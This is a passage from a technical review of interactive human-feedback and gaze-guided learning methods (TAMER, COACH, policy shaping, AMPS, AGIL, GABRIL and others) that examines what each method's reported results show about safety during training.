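People may praise a step towards the table and then forget to criticise the step back, so their feedback doesn't work as a difference of potentials. TAMER, the yes-or-no system mentioned earlier, avoids the loop by not adding praise up. Knox and Stone, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, motivated it partly by safety, since agents in areas such as driving need to learn without many harmful trials. TAMER learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction, ignoring everything that might follow.

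At B, a TAMER agent compares only the approval it expects for going back with the approval it expects for going on. It ignores the 0.5 it could earn by returning to A and starting again. But the teacher now has to look ahead for the agent, because even if reaching towards the stove leads to a burn, the agent learns to avoid it only if someone objects to the reaching itself.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found a second weakness in TAMER, described in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, when they tested it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for this, it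 drove forward.

TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower measurement of how good staying was. In a hypothetical example, if the robot predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving, one reward of 1 might lower the prediction for staying to 2.5, so the robot would move. If the ball had been a child, mild praise for stopping would have made the robot move.

### COACH: feedback on the current policy

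MacGlashan and colleagues think TAMER goes wrong because it assumes a person would always judge the same action the same way. They tested this assumption by having online participants train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's moves were scripted. In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a safe but long detour, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

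Participants praised the first step of that detour when it improved on their dog's previous behavior and criticized it when it did not. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the step an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

This matters for safety because the criticised detour avoided every forbidden square. The participants presumably disliked its length, but the agent can't tell from a single number whether "bad" means slow or dangerous. If it takes the criticism as a fixed verdict, it may learn to avoid the safe route.

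COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) instead interprets feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Suppose there are two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. If the agent picks the good one 10% of the time, its average is 1 and the advantage of the good action is 9. Once the agent picks it 90% of the time, the advantage is only 1. Praise should therefore fade as the agent improves, and a teacher whose praise fades will stop rewarding the move from A to B before looping becomes a habit.

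The feedback f directly adjusts the parameters θ of the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Praise makes an action more likely and criticism makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the feedback, f. Weak praise for staying still therefore never makes a robot less likely to stay still. In the TurtleBot tests, with one of the researchers as trainer, COACH learned all five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three and tended to forget what it had learned. The researchers recorded whether the robot learned each behaviour but did not count collisions or other mishaps.

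The robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the algorithm has to estimate which past action a person is reacting to. MacGlashan and colleagues assigned feedback to the action six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH to neural networks, found that a delay of just over a second worked for its own task and trainers. With the wrong delay, the algorithm could penalise the robot for pulling back from a stove when the person meant to criticise it for reaching towards the stove.

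Despite the "convergent" in its name, COACH can end up with a suboptimal policy under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the advantage itself, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They proved that a modified version converges for all three. Like the theorem about potentials, this guarantee is about the policy the agent has when learning ends.

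### Policy shaping: feedback as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate C of how often a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

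With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. With C = 0.6, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, so two approvals from a teacher who is often wrong leave much more doubt than two from a fairly reliable one. At C = 0.5, the labels have no effect.

Suppose Sophie is at the shelf holding the eggs, and consider only her turns towards the table and the oven. If the player has called the turn to the oven wrong twice and C is 0.8, the feedback gives that turn a probability of 0.06. Advise multiplies this by the probability from Sophie's own experience and rescales the result. If her experience favours neither turn, she will still turn to the oven about once in 17 visits. If it favours the oven nine to one, perhaps because she has had little success elsewhere, the chance is 36%. With no such preference, the chance falls below 1% after four net "wrong" labels from the better teacher or twelve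 from the worse one.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road without being run over or jumping into water. A program played the teacher, so they could control how often it spoke and how often it was right. They scored each method by its total reward over 300 games, on a scale where 0 matches an agent with no feedback:

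| Teacher | Method | Frogger | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | Reward shaping | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| | Advise | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Labels half the actions, right 80% of the time | Reward shaping | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| | Advise | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The paper doesn't report deaths separately. But a frog gains 500 points for crossing and loses 500 for dying and one for each step, so a higher total over the same number of games probably means fewer deaths in training. This result, from a simulated teacher, indirectly suggests that the agent uses the same labels more safely when it treats them as evidence than when it treats them as reward. The result holds in Frogger under both conditions, but in Pac-Man only with the perfect teacher.

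The reward-shaping agents also got caught in loops when feedback was rare or inconsistent. In Frogger the problem was so persistent that the researchers had to cut the size of the human reward to 1. In Pac-Man the agent went back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost approached, so the loop put it in danger as well as wasting time.

### GUIDE and wider exploration

Despite these problems, later systems have gone back to adding human feedback to the task's reward, which lets them use standard learning algorithms. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person labels actions in recorded play as good or bad, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent gets a bonus of 1 when its action matches the predicted best one, but only if the networks largely agree. Agreement is required because a network produces an answer even for situations unlike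 any it has seen, and a confident guess could lead the agent into a bad state.

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested live feedback from 50 people who had no training in the tasks. Each person watched an agent learn for ten minutes and moved a mouse over a scale to rate its performance moment by moment. The system added this rating to the task's reward at every step. A second network learned to predict the person's ratings and supplied them for another ten minutes after the person stopped. The tasks were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze that was only partly visible to the agent, and a chase after another player in a similar maze.

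Feedback made little difference in bowling. In the two mazes, the guided agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without human feedback, and up to 50% higher than that of an improved version of TAMER. The guided agents reached the unguided agents' level in half the training time. These figures are the largest gaps, not averages over tasks and people.

The researchers suspected that human feedback helps because it makes agents explore better. In the treasure maze, they measured how much of the map an agent had uncovered at each step of an episode. After two minutes of feedback, guided agents were uncovering the maze faster than unguided ones. They stayed ahead for the first ten minutes, but the difference later disappeared. The comparison used only the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests, whose agents performed better in general, so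 it may overstate the effect for an average trainer.

In Sophie's Kitchen, guidance had the opposite effect and halved the number of different states Sophie visited. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this contrast. A player who knows the recipe wants Sophie to follow it, while someone looking for hidden treasure will approve of an agent that explores new areas.

The mazes in GUIDE contained no hazards, and the researchers did not measure harm. If 5% of the squares had hidden traps, an agent that entered 40 new squares would hit two on average, and one that entered 20 would hit one. A person who could see no more than the agent could not warn it. The guided agent might still hit fewer traps over a whole training run if it learned in half the time. GUIDE also measured what the agents had seen rather than where they had been. For hazards visible from a distance, such as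 a cliff or a fire, seeing more of the map early could make exploration safer, provided the agent already recognizes the danger.

Human feedback also arrives late. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people's ratings in the mazes referred to what the agent had done one second earlier. A rating with that delay can discourage the agent from repeating a wrong turn, but it comes too late to prevent a fall.

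Another problem is that the network that replaces the person treats feedback as a fixed function of the state and the action, while the experiment with the virtual dog suggests that people don't give feedback that way. A person who notices an agent circling to get approval can stop approving, but the network will keep rewarding whatever the person used to praise. If the agent finds a loop or a dangerous shortcut during the second ten minutes, nobody is there to notice and change the reward.

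## Does it help if teacher and learner can see each other's attention?

Teachers do better when they can see what a robot is looking at. In experiments at MIT, teachers who could see this timed their guidance better and noticed misunderstandings sooner. A robot can also save its untested actions for moments when the teacher is watching. There is less evidence about harm, because the experiments measured timing, communication errors, task time and reward, and none compared how often the learner did something dangerous.

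### Sophie looks before she acts

Players of the guided version of Sophie's Kitchen could mark an object for Sophie's next action, but they had to guess when she needed help. Thomaz therefore made Sophie look around during the pause before each action. She finds the actions whose Q-values are within a fixed margin of the best one, then looks at the object of each for one second. If she rates picking up the flour, the eggs and the tray about equally, she looks at each in turn. If one action stands out, she looks once and acts. A long series of looks therefore signals uncertainty, and Sophie speeds up as she learns.

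Thomaz put the game online and compared players who had only the guidance channel with players who also saw the gaze. The statistics imply 53 players in this comparison. She recorded how many actions Sophie rated about equally each time a player marked an object. Her two categories, "three or more" and "three or fewer", overlap, so their shares add up to more than 100%. The excess is the share at exactly three, and the rest follows by subtraction:

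| Actions rated about equally | Guidance only | Guidance and gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more (high uncertainty) | 36% | 48% |
| Three or fewer (low uncertainty) | 85% | 79% |
| One or two (calculated) | 64% | 52% |
| Exactly three (calculated) | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five (calculated) | 15% | 21% |

Both reported differences were significant on a one-tailed test, t(51) = 1.96 and −2.22. With gaze, teachers gave more of their guidance when Sophie had many options, but they still gave about half of it when she had only one or two.

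Part of the benefit may come from the length of Sophie's pauses rather than her gaze. In the version with gaze, Sophie paused longer when there were more options, which gave players more time to click when she was unsure. In the version without gaze, every pause was the same length. Thomaz says that players without gaze also had ample opportunity to give guidance, but a longer wait may itself prompt people to help. Testing a version with longer pauses and no gaze would separate the two effects.

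The game logged every disaster, but Thomaz's comparison covers only the timing of guidance. MacQuarrie (2012) summarises the 2008 journal article on these experiments. That summary also describes the result as a change in timing and mentions no failure counts.

Better timing may not reduce disasters, because Sophie's gaze shows which actions are close in value, not which ones are dangerous. Suppose small penalties have pushed the value of every familiar action well below that of a disastrous one Sophie has never tried. The disastrous action is then the only candidate, so she gives its object a single short look, and the player will probably read this as confidence.

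Sophie's gaze could give the player a useful warning when she stands at the oven holding the eggs, because she looks at them first if putting them down is among her best-rated actions. But the player still can't mark an action that would take her away from the oven. The undo rule might move her away if criticism given during the look could still reverse her turn towards the oven, but neither group of players had that rule.

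### Checking what the robot has understood

A player can click on an object to show Sophie exactly which one they mean, but a physical robot has to recognise a pointing hand and a spoken phrase, and it sometimes gets them wrong. Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) studied this problem with Leonardo in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, and Thomaz's thesis gives the detailed results.

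Twenty-one people who had never worked with the robot Leonardo taught it the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. The researchers discarded three sessions, two because the robot malfunctioned and one because the participant lost track of the task, leaving nine people in each of two conditions. In one condition, Leonardo looked where the person pointed, followed their face, and shrugged or looked puzzled when it didn't understand. In the other, it stared straight ahead except just before pressing or pointing to a button, and it revealed what it knew only when asked.

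| | With expressive cues | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per session | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Most errors in one session | 6 | 11 |
| Task time, all sessions | 105 s | 176 s |
| Task time, at most one error | 90 s | 82 s |
| Task time, two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s |
| Requests to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 |

The difference in task time was not significant over all sessions (p = .082), but it was among sessions with at least two errors (p = .008). The second comparison covers only ten people, because the averages fit only if six people with cues and four without had two or more errors. Those without cues averaged at least six errors each, while those with cues averaged between three and four. Some of the extra time without cues therefore came from having more errors to deal with, rather than from taking longer over each one.

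The cues don't seem to have prevented the first mistakes. Thomaz observed that people started with similar mistakes in both conditions, and more of the people with cues made at least two errors. The cues may instead have kept a few errors from turning into many. Even this is uncertain, since leaving out the worst session in each group reduces the averages to 2.0 and 2.4.

The videos show how the cues could have had this effect. A person who wanted to name the blue button but saw Leonardo's gaze stuck on the red one might quickly point to the red button and name it instead, so the robot still learned a correct label. People also tended to hold a pointing gesture until Leonardo looked at the right button. Without the gaze, they pointed and spoke at normal human speed, which was too fast for the robot, and they didn't discover a wrong label until Leonardo tried to use it, when it was harder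 to work out what had gone wrong.

In sessions with at most one error, the cues increased the time needed to name the buttons from 25 seconds to 41. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) found a related pattern in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*. A robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference in an easy task, but it improved people's recall and speed when they had more steps to memorise or were interrupted. Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) report that a robot called Junior used such cues to reduce the effect of errors while people taught it about objects.

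Leonardo's communication errors in the button task could not hurt anyone, but they matter for safety because a misread gesture directs a robot to the wrong object. If a person points at a cup and the robot looks at the hot stove ring beside it, the person can step in before the arm moves. The person has little time to do so if the robot acts as soon as it has looked.

### Saving new actions for when someone is watching

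A home robot may know one good way to put away cups and still be looking for a faster one. If it experiments while everyone is out, it may leave broken glass all over the kitchen. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, use this example to introduce attention-modified policy shaping, or AMPS. It extends policy shaping, the method that treats "right" and "wrong" labels as evidence about actions. For each state, the robot records which actions the teacher has seen and which have received more approval than criticism. It then chooses as follows:

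- If the teacher is watching, the robot picks an action the teacher has not yet seen with probability ½, and otherwise picks an approved one.
- If the teacher is not watching, it picks an approved action.
- If no action of the required kind exists in that state, it falls back on ordinary policy shaping and considers all its actions.

The researchers first tested the rule in a simulation in which a robot pushes a cup across a table of 6 by 8 squares to a goal on the edge. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, pushing the cup off the table costs 125, and every other push costs 1. A program plays the teacher. While "attentive", it responds to 90% of pushes, approving those towards the goal and criticising those away from it. The table gives the average total reward over 100 episodes:

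| Episodes with the teacher watching | Policy shaping | AMPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 4,878 | 7,024 | 44% |
| 50 of 100 | 5,441 | 6,854 | 26% |
| All 100 | 6,446 | 6,832 | 6% |

AMPS helped most when the teacher was usually away. In the first row, the two methods did about equally well while the teacher watched at the start, and AMPS did better once the teacher stopped watching. AMPS earned slightly less reward when the teacher watched constantly than when the teacher watched 20 episodes, probably because it experiments more when someone is watching.

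Kessler Faulkner and colleagues call the unattended behaviour safer, but they measured reward and did not report how often the cup fell. The gap of about 2,150 points in the first row would equal 17 falls if falls explained all of it, but missed goals and wasted pushes also lower the reward, so the difference in falls could be much smaller.

They then tried the method on a real arm with 14 people and kept the data from ten. Each person gave feedback for ten episodes, sat behind a curtain for five, gave feedback for four more and left the robot alone for the last one. Total reward over these 20 episodes was −127 with AMPS and −181 with policy shaping, but the difference was not significant (p = .79). The researchers continued each robot's learning in simulation up to episode 150, where AMPS earned about 14% more reward, but this difference was not significant either (p = .085).

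In both tests, the researchers set the periods of attention in advance, so the robot always knew whether someone was watching. A real robot would have to infer this from what it sees. It could mistake a person who is merely facing it for a supervisor, and then try something new when no one is supervising it.

AMPS moves some of the risk of untested actions into periods when someone is present. Even with perfect detection of attention, this reduces damage only if that person can stop the robot. The robot announced the direction of each push before making it, which would have given a person time to object. But the participants' task was only to click "Good" or "Bad" after the push, too late to save any cup that fell.

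Approval is also a poor measure of safety. The researchers asked participants to judge only the direction of the last push, so approval meant only that the push moved the cup the right way. A person might approve a fast push across an empty table, and the robot could repeat it later when a child's hand is in the way, unless its description of the state includes the hand.

Under the fallback rule, an unattended robot still explores as usual if the cup slips into a square where the teacher has approved nothing. *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) proposes two algorithms that look for actions similar to those the teacher approved elsewhere. This could keep the robot from choosing without guidance, but similar actions can have very different results. For example, pushing a cup to the left is harmless in the middle of a table but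 breaks the cup at the left edge.

### Asking the teacher to look

A robot can also deal with an unfamiliar state by asking for the teacher's attention. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) adds this to AMPS. The robot asks if no action in its current state has received more approval than criticism and enough actions have passed since its last request. Once the teacher has approved one action in a state, the robot stops asking there.

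In a simulated task of sorting four cups by colour, the new version earned 11% more reward over 100 episodes than AMPS with a teacher who looked in at regular intervals. The teacher attended to only 19 actions instead of 185, so better timing more than made up for the reduced attention.

Twelve people then supervised a real robot doing the same task while copying lists of words by hand. Each person worked with three versions of the system for 12 robot actions each:

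| | Robot asks when unsure | Robot asks at intervals | Person decides when to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that received feedback | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Words copied | 136 | 120 | 77 |

People got more of their own work done when the robot asked only if it was unsure. When the researchers continued the learning in simulation, all three versions performed almost identically. This is weak evidence about the quality of the supervision, since every robot began with the same 47 training actions and people then supervised it only briefly.

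After asking for help, the robot waited for the person to arrive before it acted. In a kitchen, this rule could keep a robot from trying the stove alone for the first time. The required break between requests weakens that protection. In the simulation, the robot had to let two actions pass before asking again, so if it entered three unfamiliar states in a row, it would ask in the first and act without help in the other two. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose the break to protect the teacher's time, which made sense in a task where the worst single outcome was a 10-point penalty for declaring the cups sorted too early. Near a real hazard, the robot would have to be able to interrupt the person even if it had just asked for help.

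Participants wore a red jacket, and this robot detected them with an overhead camera that checked for red in front of the table. It would have counted a person who stood there reading the word list as attentive.

### Reading a face before touching an object

Infants often look at a parent before they touch something new, and they hold back if the parent looks frightened. Psychologists call this *social referencing*. *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) describes a version built for the robot Leonardo. Leonardo uses a person's emotional reaction to help form its own appraisal of a new situation, and this appraisal guides its behaviour.

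A frown at the hot stove ring could lower the Q-value of touching it before the robot has tried, whereas praise and criticism come after an action. This is an advantage for learning without accidents. The person only needs to know that the object is bad, not what the robot is planning or which action to recommend.

The robot has to know what the person is frowning at. MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo* describes how the robot Leonardo works this out by tracking where the person's head is turned or where they point. Leonardo is then more likely to focus on an object there. It adds up the relative looking time for each object and takes the one with the highest total as the subject of the communication. It also looks back at the person to check where their attention is. Two videos show that the robot and a person can settle on the same object this way, which is a necessary step but doesn't show that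 the robot avoids harm.

Adding up looking time could pick out the wrong object in an emergency. Suppose a person has been watching a cup for several seconds, then glances at the stove and looks alarmed. The cup still has the longer total, so Leonardo might learn to avoid the cup instead of the stove. A system for hazardous settings would probably have to give more weight to where the person is looking when their expression changes.

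*Development of first social referencing skills* proposes that a robot could learn social referencing without built-in knowledge that its human partner is an agent. A simple system linking sensations to movements would be enough, provided that the partner responds emotionally to the robot's own expressions. This would make social referencing easier to build, but the robot couldn't use a person's frightened face to avoid accidents until it had learned what the expression means.

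Thomaz and Breazeal's system for exploring toy boxes, which gives the robot Leonardo novelty and mastery drives, also makes the robot look at its human partner. Leonardo glances at the partner more often while carrying out a task it is unsure of, and looks at them after trying an action they suggested. The second look invites feedback, but only after the action is over. To prevent a first accident, the robot would have to look up before it acts and wait long enough for the person to react.

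## How is human eye gaze built into deep learning agents, and are they safer for it?

Human gaze data has helped deep learning agents score higher in video games and drive somewhat better in simulators, but there is almost no evidence on whether it reduces the harm they do while learning. In most studies, researchers record a person's eye movements during the task, before the agent's training begins. Unlike a teacher who points at objects during training, this person may be absent when the agent acts, and so unable to stop it.

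An agent's risk of causing harm during training depends on how it learns. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations. In the simplest form, the agent takes no actions during training, so it can't cause an accident until someone deploys it. But a reinforcement learning agent can do harm from its first step. Most research on gaze concerns imitation learning.

### From eye movements to a gaze map

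An eye tracker records where a person is looking on a screen many times a second. For *AGIL* (Attention Guided Imitation Learning), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used one to record the gaze of three amateurs playing eight Atari games. People need about a quarter of a second to react, so the game advanced only while the player pressed a key. The recordings cover 1,335 minutes of play and about 1.6 million images.

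A single gaze point is a poor training target because eye trackers are slightly inaccurate and people see a small area sharply. Researchers therefore replace each point with a Gaussian, a round spot that fades towards its edge. In AGIL, the Gaussian's standard deviation is one degree of visual angle, or about two pixels in the 84-pixel-wide image that the network receives. The result is a *gaze map*, an image-shaped grid of numbers that are highest where the person looked.

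*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adds gaze points from earlier and later frames to each map. People remember what they have just looked at, and their eyes often reach an object shortly before it matters. The Atari version multiplies a gaze point's strength by 0.7 for each frame it is away from the current one, so a point two frames away counts about half as much as a current one.

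An agent that uses gaze maps while it plays needs a way to get them without a person, so AGIL trains a second network, the gaze predictor, to produce them from the game images. Fifteen minutes of play was enough for good predictions in all eight games, but the predictor partly learns the habits of the player it was trained on. The average correlation between predicted and real maps was 0.478 when training and test data came from the same player and 0.387 when they came from different players.

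### The car that waits for its own brake light

Gaze may help most with *causal confusion*, in which an agent relies on a feature that accompanies the right action without causing it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings made inside the cab. The images show both the traffic light and a dashboard lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. Every image of braking shows the lamp lit, so the network can copy the driver perfectly by braking whenever the lamp is on. When the network drives, the lamp stays off until the car brakes, so the car runs a red light.

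More recordings of the same kind won't help, because the lamp is lit in those too. A reinforcement learning agent could discover the mistake, but only by running red lights. Gaze data could reveal it without an accident, because the driver looked at the traffic light and not at the lamp.

To make this precise, let S stand for the features that should determine the action and T for all the others. A policy π, which here receives an image o, is robust to the irrelevant features if

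$$P(\pi(o) \mid do(S=s, T=t)) = P(\pi(o) \mid do(S=s, T=t'))$$

for all values s, t and $t'$. The term "do" means that someone sets the values instead of merely observing them. If the traffic light stays red and someone switches the lamp off, the car should still brake.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy has this property if the person's gaze doesn't depend on T and the network's internal features carry exactly the information in the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition fully holds, because experts get distracted and a good policy needs more information than gaze provides. A driver may look at the same spot whether the light is red or green, so the map alone doesn't determine when the car should stop. A robust policy can also be unsafe, since a car that never brakes satisfies the equation.

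### Ways to put gaze into a network

The simplest way to give an agent gaze data is to add the gaze map to the image as an extra channel, next to red, green and blue. Another is to use the map as a mask, multiplying each pixel by the map's value there so that everything away from the gaze goes dark. AGIL feeds the masked image and the original through two parallel branches and averages the results. Some systems instead crop the image to the area around the gaze.

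All of these methods need a gaze predictor while the agent runs, and if the predictor misses a pedestrian, a mask darkens the pedestrian. Other methods use gaze only in training. *Gaze-modulated dropout* randomly switches off parts of the network, mostly those that process areas far from the gaze, although its original version also needs predicted gaze while the agent runs. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) trains one network to predict both the person's action and gaze, and reports significantly higher task completion than imitation learning without gaze. Gaze can also be used in pretraining, before the network learns the task, or to penalize the network for neglecting places where the person looked.

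Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, proposed a penalty of this last kind, the coverage-based gaze loss. It compares the gaze map g with the network's activation map f, which records how strongly an inner layer responds to each part of the image:

$$\text{CGL} = \sum_{i} g_i \log \frac{g_i + \epsilon}{f'_i + \epsilon}, \qquad f'_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

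The second formula, called a softmax, rescales the activations so that they add up to 1. The tiny constant ε just prevents division by zero. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary imitation error.

Suppose the image from the cab has only four cells, and the driver's gaze falls 80% on the traffic light and 20% on the road. The table shows three hypothetical networks. Each has an activation of 2 in the cells listed and 0 in the others.

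| | Traffic light | Sky | Road | Dashboard lamp | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's gaze | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Network active at the lamp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.84 |
| Network active at the light and the lamp | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Network active at the light | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

For the first network, the penalty is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.096) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.096) = 1.69 + 0.15 = 1.84. If the network becomes active at the traffic light, most of this penalty disappears.

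Saran and Short wanted to leave the network free to use places where nobody looked, which may also matter. The last two rows show that the formula doesn't quite achieve this. Because the rescaled activations sum to 1, dropping the lamp cuts the penalty from 0.72 to 0.24, even though the lamp's own term is zero. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the lamp, which is useful, but it also discourages it from using a child whom the driver noticed without looking directly.

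GABRIL goes further and penalises the squared difference between the two maps at every pixel, so it discourages activity away from the gaze directly rather than only as a side effect.

### What gaze did for imitation

AGIL scored higher than plain imitation in all eight games. The gain ranged from 3% in Freeway, where plain imitation was already near the maximum, to more than 1,100% in Breakout, where the average score rose from 1.6 to 19.9. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network correctly predicted 62% of the player's actions, up from 46%. When two identical enemies are on the screen, the player's gaze shows which one the next move is meant for.

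Some of AGIL's improvement comes from its larger network rather than from gaze, since the network also beat plain imitation when Saran and Short fed the unmasked image into both branches. In their test on 20 games with 15 minutes of demonstrations, AGIL improved on plain imitation by an average of 10%, while the coverage penalty improved on it by 95%. These averages can mislead because a game with a very low starting score can dominate them.

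Saran and Short also added a misleading cue like the dashboard lamp by printing the player's previous action on every image. Plain imitation lost 48% of its score on average and imitation with the gaze penalty lost 34%, so gaze reduced the confusion but far from eliminated it.

Two of the three learning methods in Saran and Short's study do act during training. One first experiments by itself to learn how actions change the game. The other, T-REX, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations and then trains a reinforcement learning agent on it. The gaze penalty raised T-REX's final score by about 390% on average, with a standard error of about 200 percentage points. Saran and Short don't report how often either kind of agent lost a life while learning.

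#### A driving test

GABRIL offers the most relevant test, because its agents also drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. Banayeeanzade and colleagues chose ten driving tasks in which they expected causal confusion and recorded 200 demonstrations, 71 minutes in all, discarding any with a collision. They then compared GABRIL with earlier methods. The score is a percentage that combines how much of the route the car completed with collisions and other measures:

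| Use of gaze | Routes from the demonstrations | New routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 17.0 |
| Coverage-based penalty | 37.1 | 11.6 |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 46.4 | 14.2 |
| Extra input channel | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| Predicting gaze and action together | 49.6 | 25.3 |
| Mask beside the original image (AGIL) | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| Training on selectively blurred images | 54.4 | 18.0 |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 56.5 | 18.9 |
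| GABRIL | 57.9 | 25.6 |

GABRIL gained about eight points on both kinds of route. Three of the other methods did worse on both than using no gaze, including the coverage penalty that had done well in Atari games. So recording gaze is not enough to improve an agent, and a method that helps in one setting may hurt in another. Each row comes from a single trained network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

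The score also makes it hard to tell whether the cars became safer. A car that stops at a junction and never moves again loses points without hitting anyone, so a higher score could come from more finished routes rather than fewer collisions. Even the best method scored only about 26% on new routes.

GABRIL was not designed to address causal confusion over time. A driver's action in one frame is usually the same as in the previous frame, so a network can do well on the recordings by repeating its last action. This is dangerous when the action has to change, and a map of where the driver looked doesn't directly correct the error.

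#### Gaze and logical rules

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, May 2026) describes GRAIL, a method that applies gaze to statements about objects instead of to pixels. One network estimates the probability of facts such as "the player is close to an enemy". The system multiplies each probability by a score for how much predicted gaze falls on the objects involved. It then chooses an action using hand-written rules, whose weights it learns from demonstrations.

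If a fact involves two objects, the score is 1 minus the product of the shares of gaze that miss each object. If 50% of the gaze falls on the player and 5% on the enemy, the score is 1 − 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.525. Multiplying by this score reduces a 0.9 probability that they are close to 0.47. With no gaze on either object, the probability would drop to zero, however close the enemy was.

In the game Asterix, GRAIL averaged 6,308 points, compared with 2,519 for the same system without gaze and 306 for plain imitation. In Seaquest, GRAIL averaged 502 points with gaze and 454 without. That difference could be due to chance, since each system played 50 test games and the reported spreads appear to be standard deviations of more than 200 points. Gaze therefore made a clear difference in one of these two games, while the switch to objects and rules helped in both. In Freeway, GRAIL scored 30.0 and plain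 imitation 29.7.

### What gaze and marked objects did for reinforcement learning

Saran and Short's findings suggest that gaze could help an agent explore. They compared human gaze with the attention of reinforcement learning agents that had learned to play six games well. For every game, human gaze was more similar to the attention of the agent that played that game than to that of any other agent. The agents had learned where to attend through extensive trial and error, without any gaze data, so gaze might give a new agent some of that knowledge before its first action.

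*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) uses mouse clicks instead of an eye tracker. A person clicks on the parts of an image that matter for a task, such as the handle of a drawer, and the program puts a Gaussian around each click. A handful of marked images is enough to train a network that marks the rest. A ready-made predictor of what draws the eye did not work as a substitute because it picked out the robot's arm and missed the handle.

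The researchers compared several ways to use these maps on four simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or a door:

| Input to the agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | |
| Image only | 46% |
| Map only | 5% |
| Masked image | 36% |
| Image with the map as an extra channel | 58% |
| **Pretrained transformer network** | |
| Image only | 48% |
| Image, with maps used only in pretraining | 57% |
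| Image and map, with maps also used in pretraining | 65% |

In pretraining, the program hides three quarters of the patches in an image and its map, and the network learns to fill in the gaps. This teaches it how important objects look, and part of the benefit remains when it later receives only the image. Masking the image with the map made the agent worse, but AGIL's mask helped in the driving test. AGIL also keeps an unmasked copy of the image, which may explain the difference.

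None of this changes the agent's exploration rule. A map can show the network where the handle is, but not that a fast swing will break it. An agent that learns sooner may have fewer accidents in total, as Sophie did, but Liang and colleagues measured success and reward, not collisions. On a real robot, successes rose from 14 to 27 out of 40, but that robot learned by imitation, so the result doesn't involve exploration.

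#### Carrying a warning from one scene to another

EXPAND, described in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), combines attention cues with warnings about particular actions. A person watches a recording of the agent, labels its actions "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter. The program blurs everything outside the boxes and trains the network to give the blurred image the same Q-values as the original.

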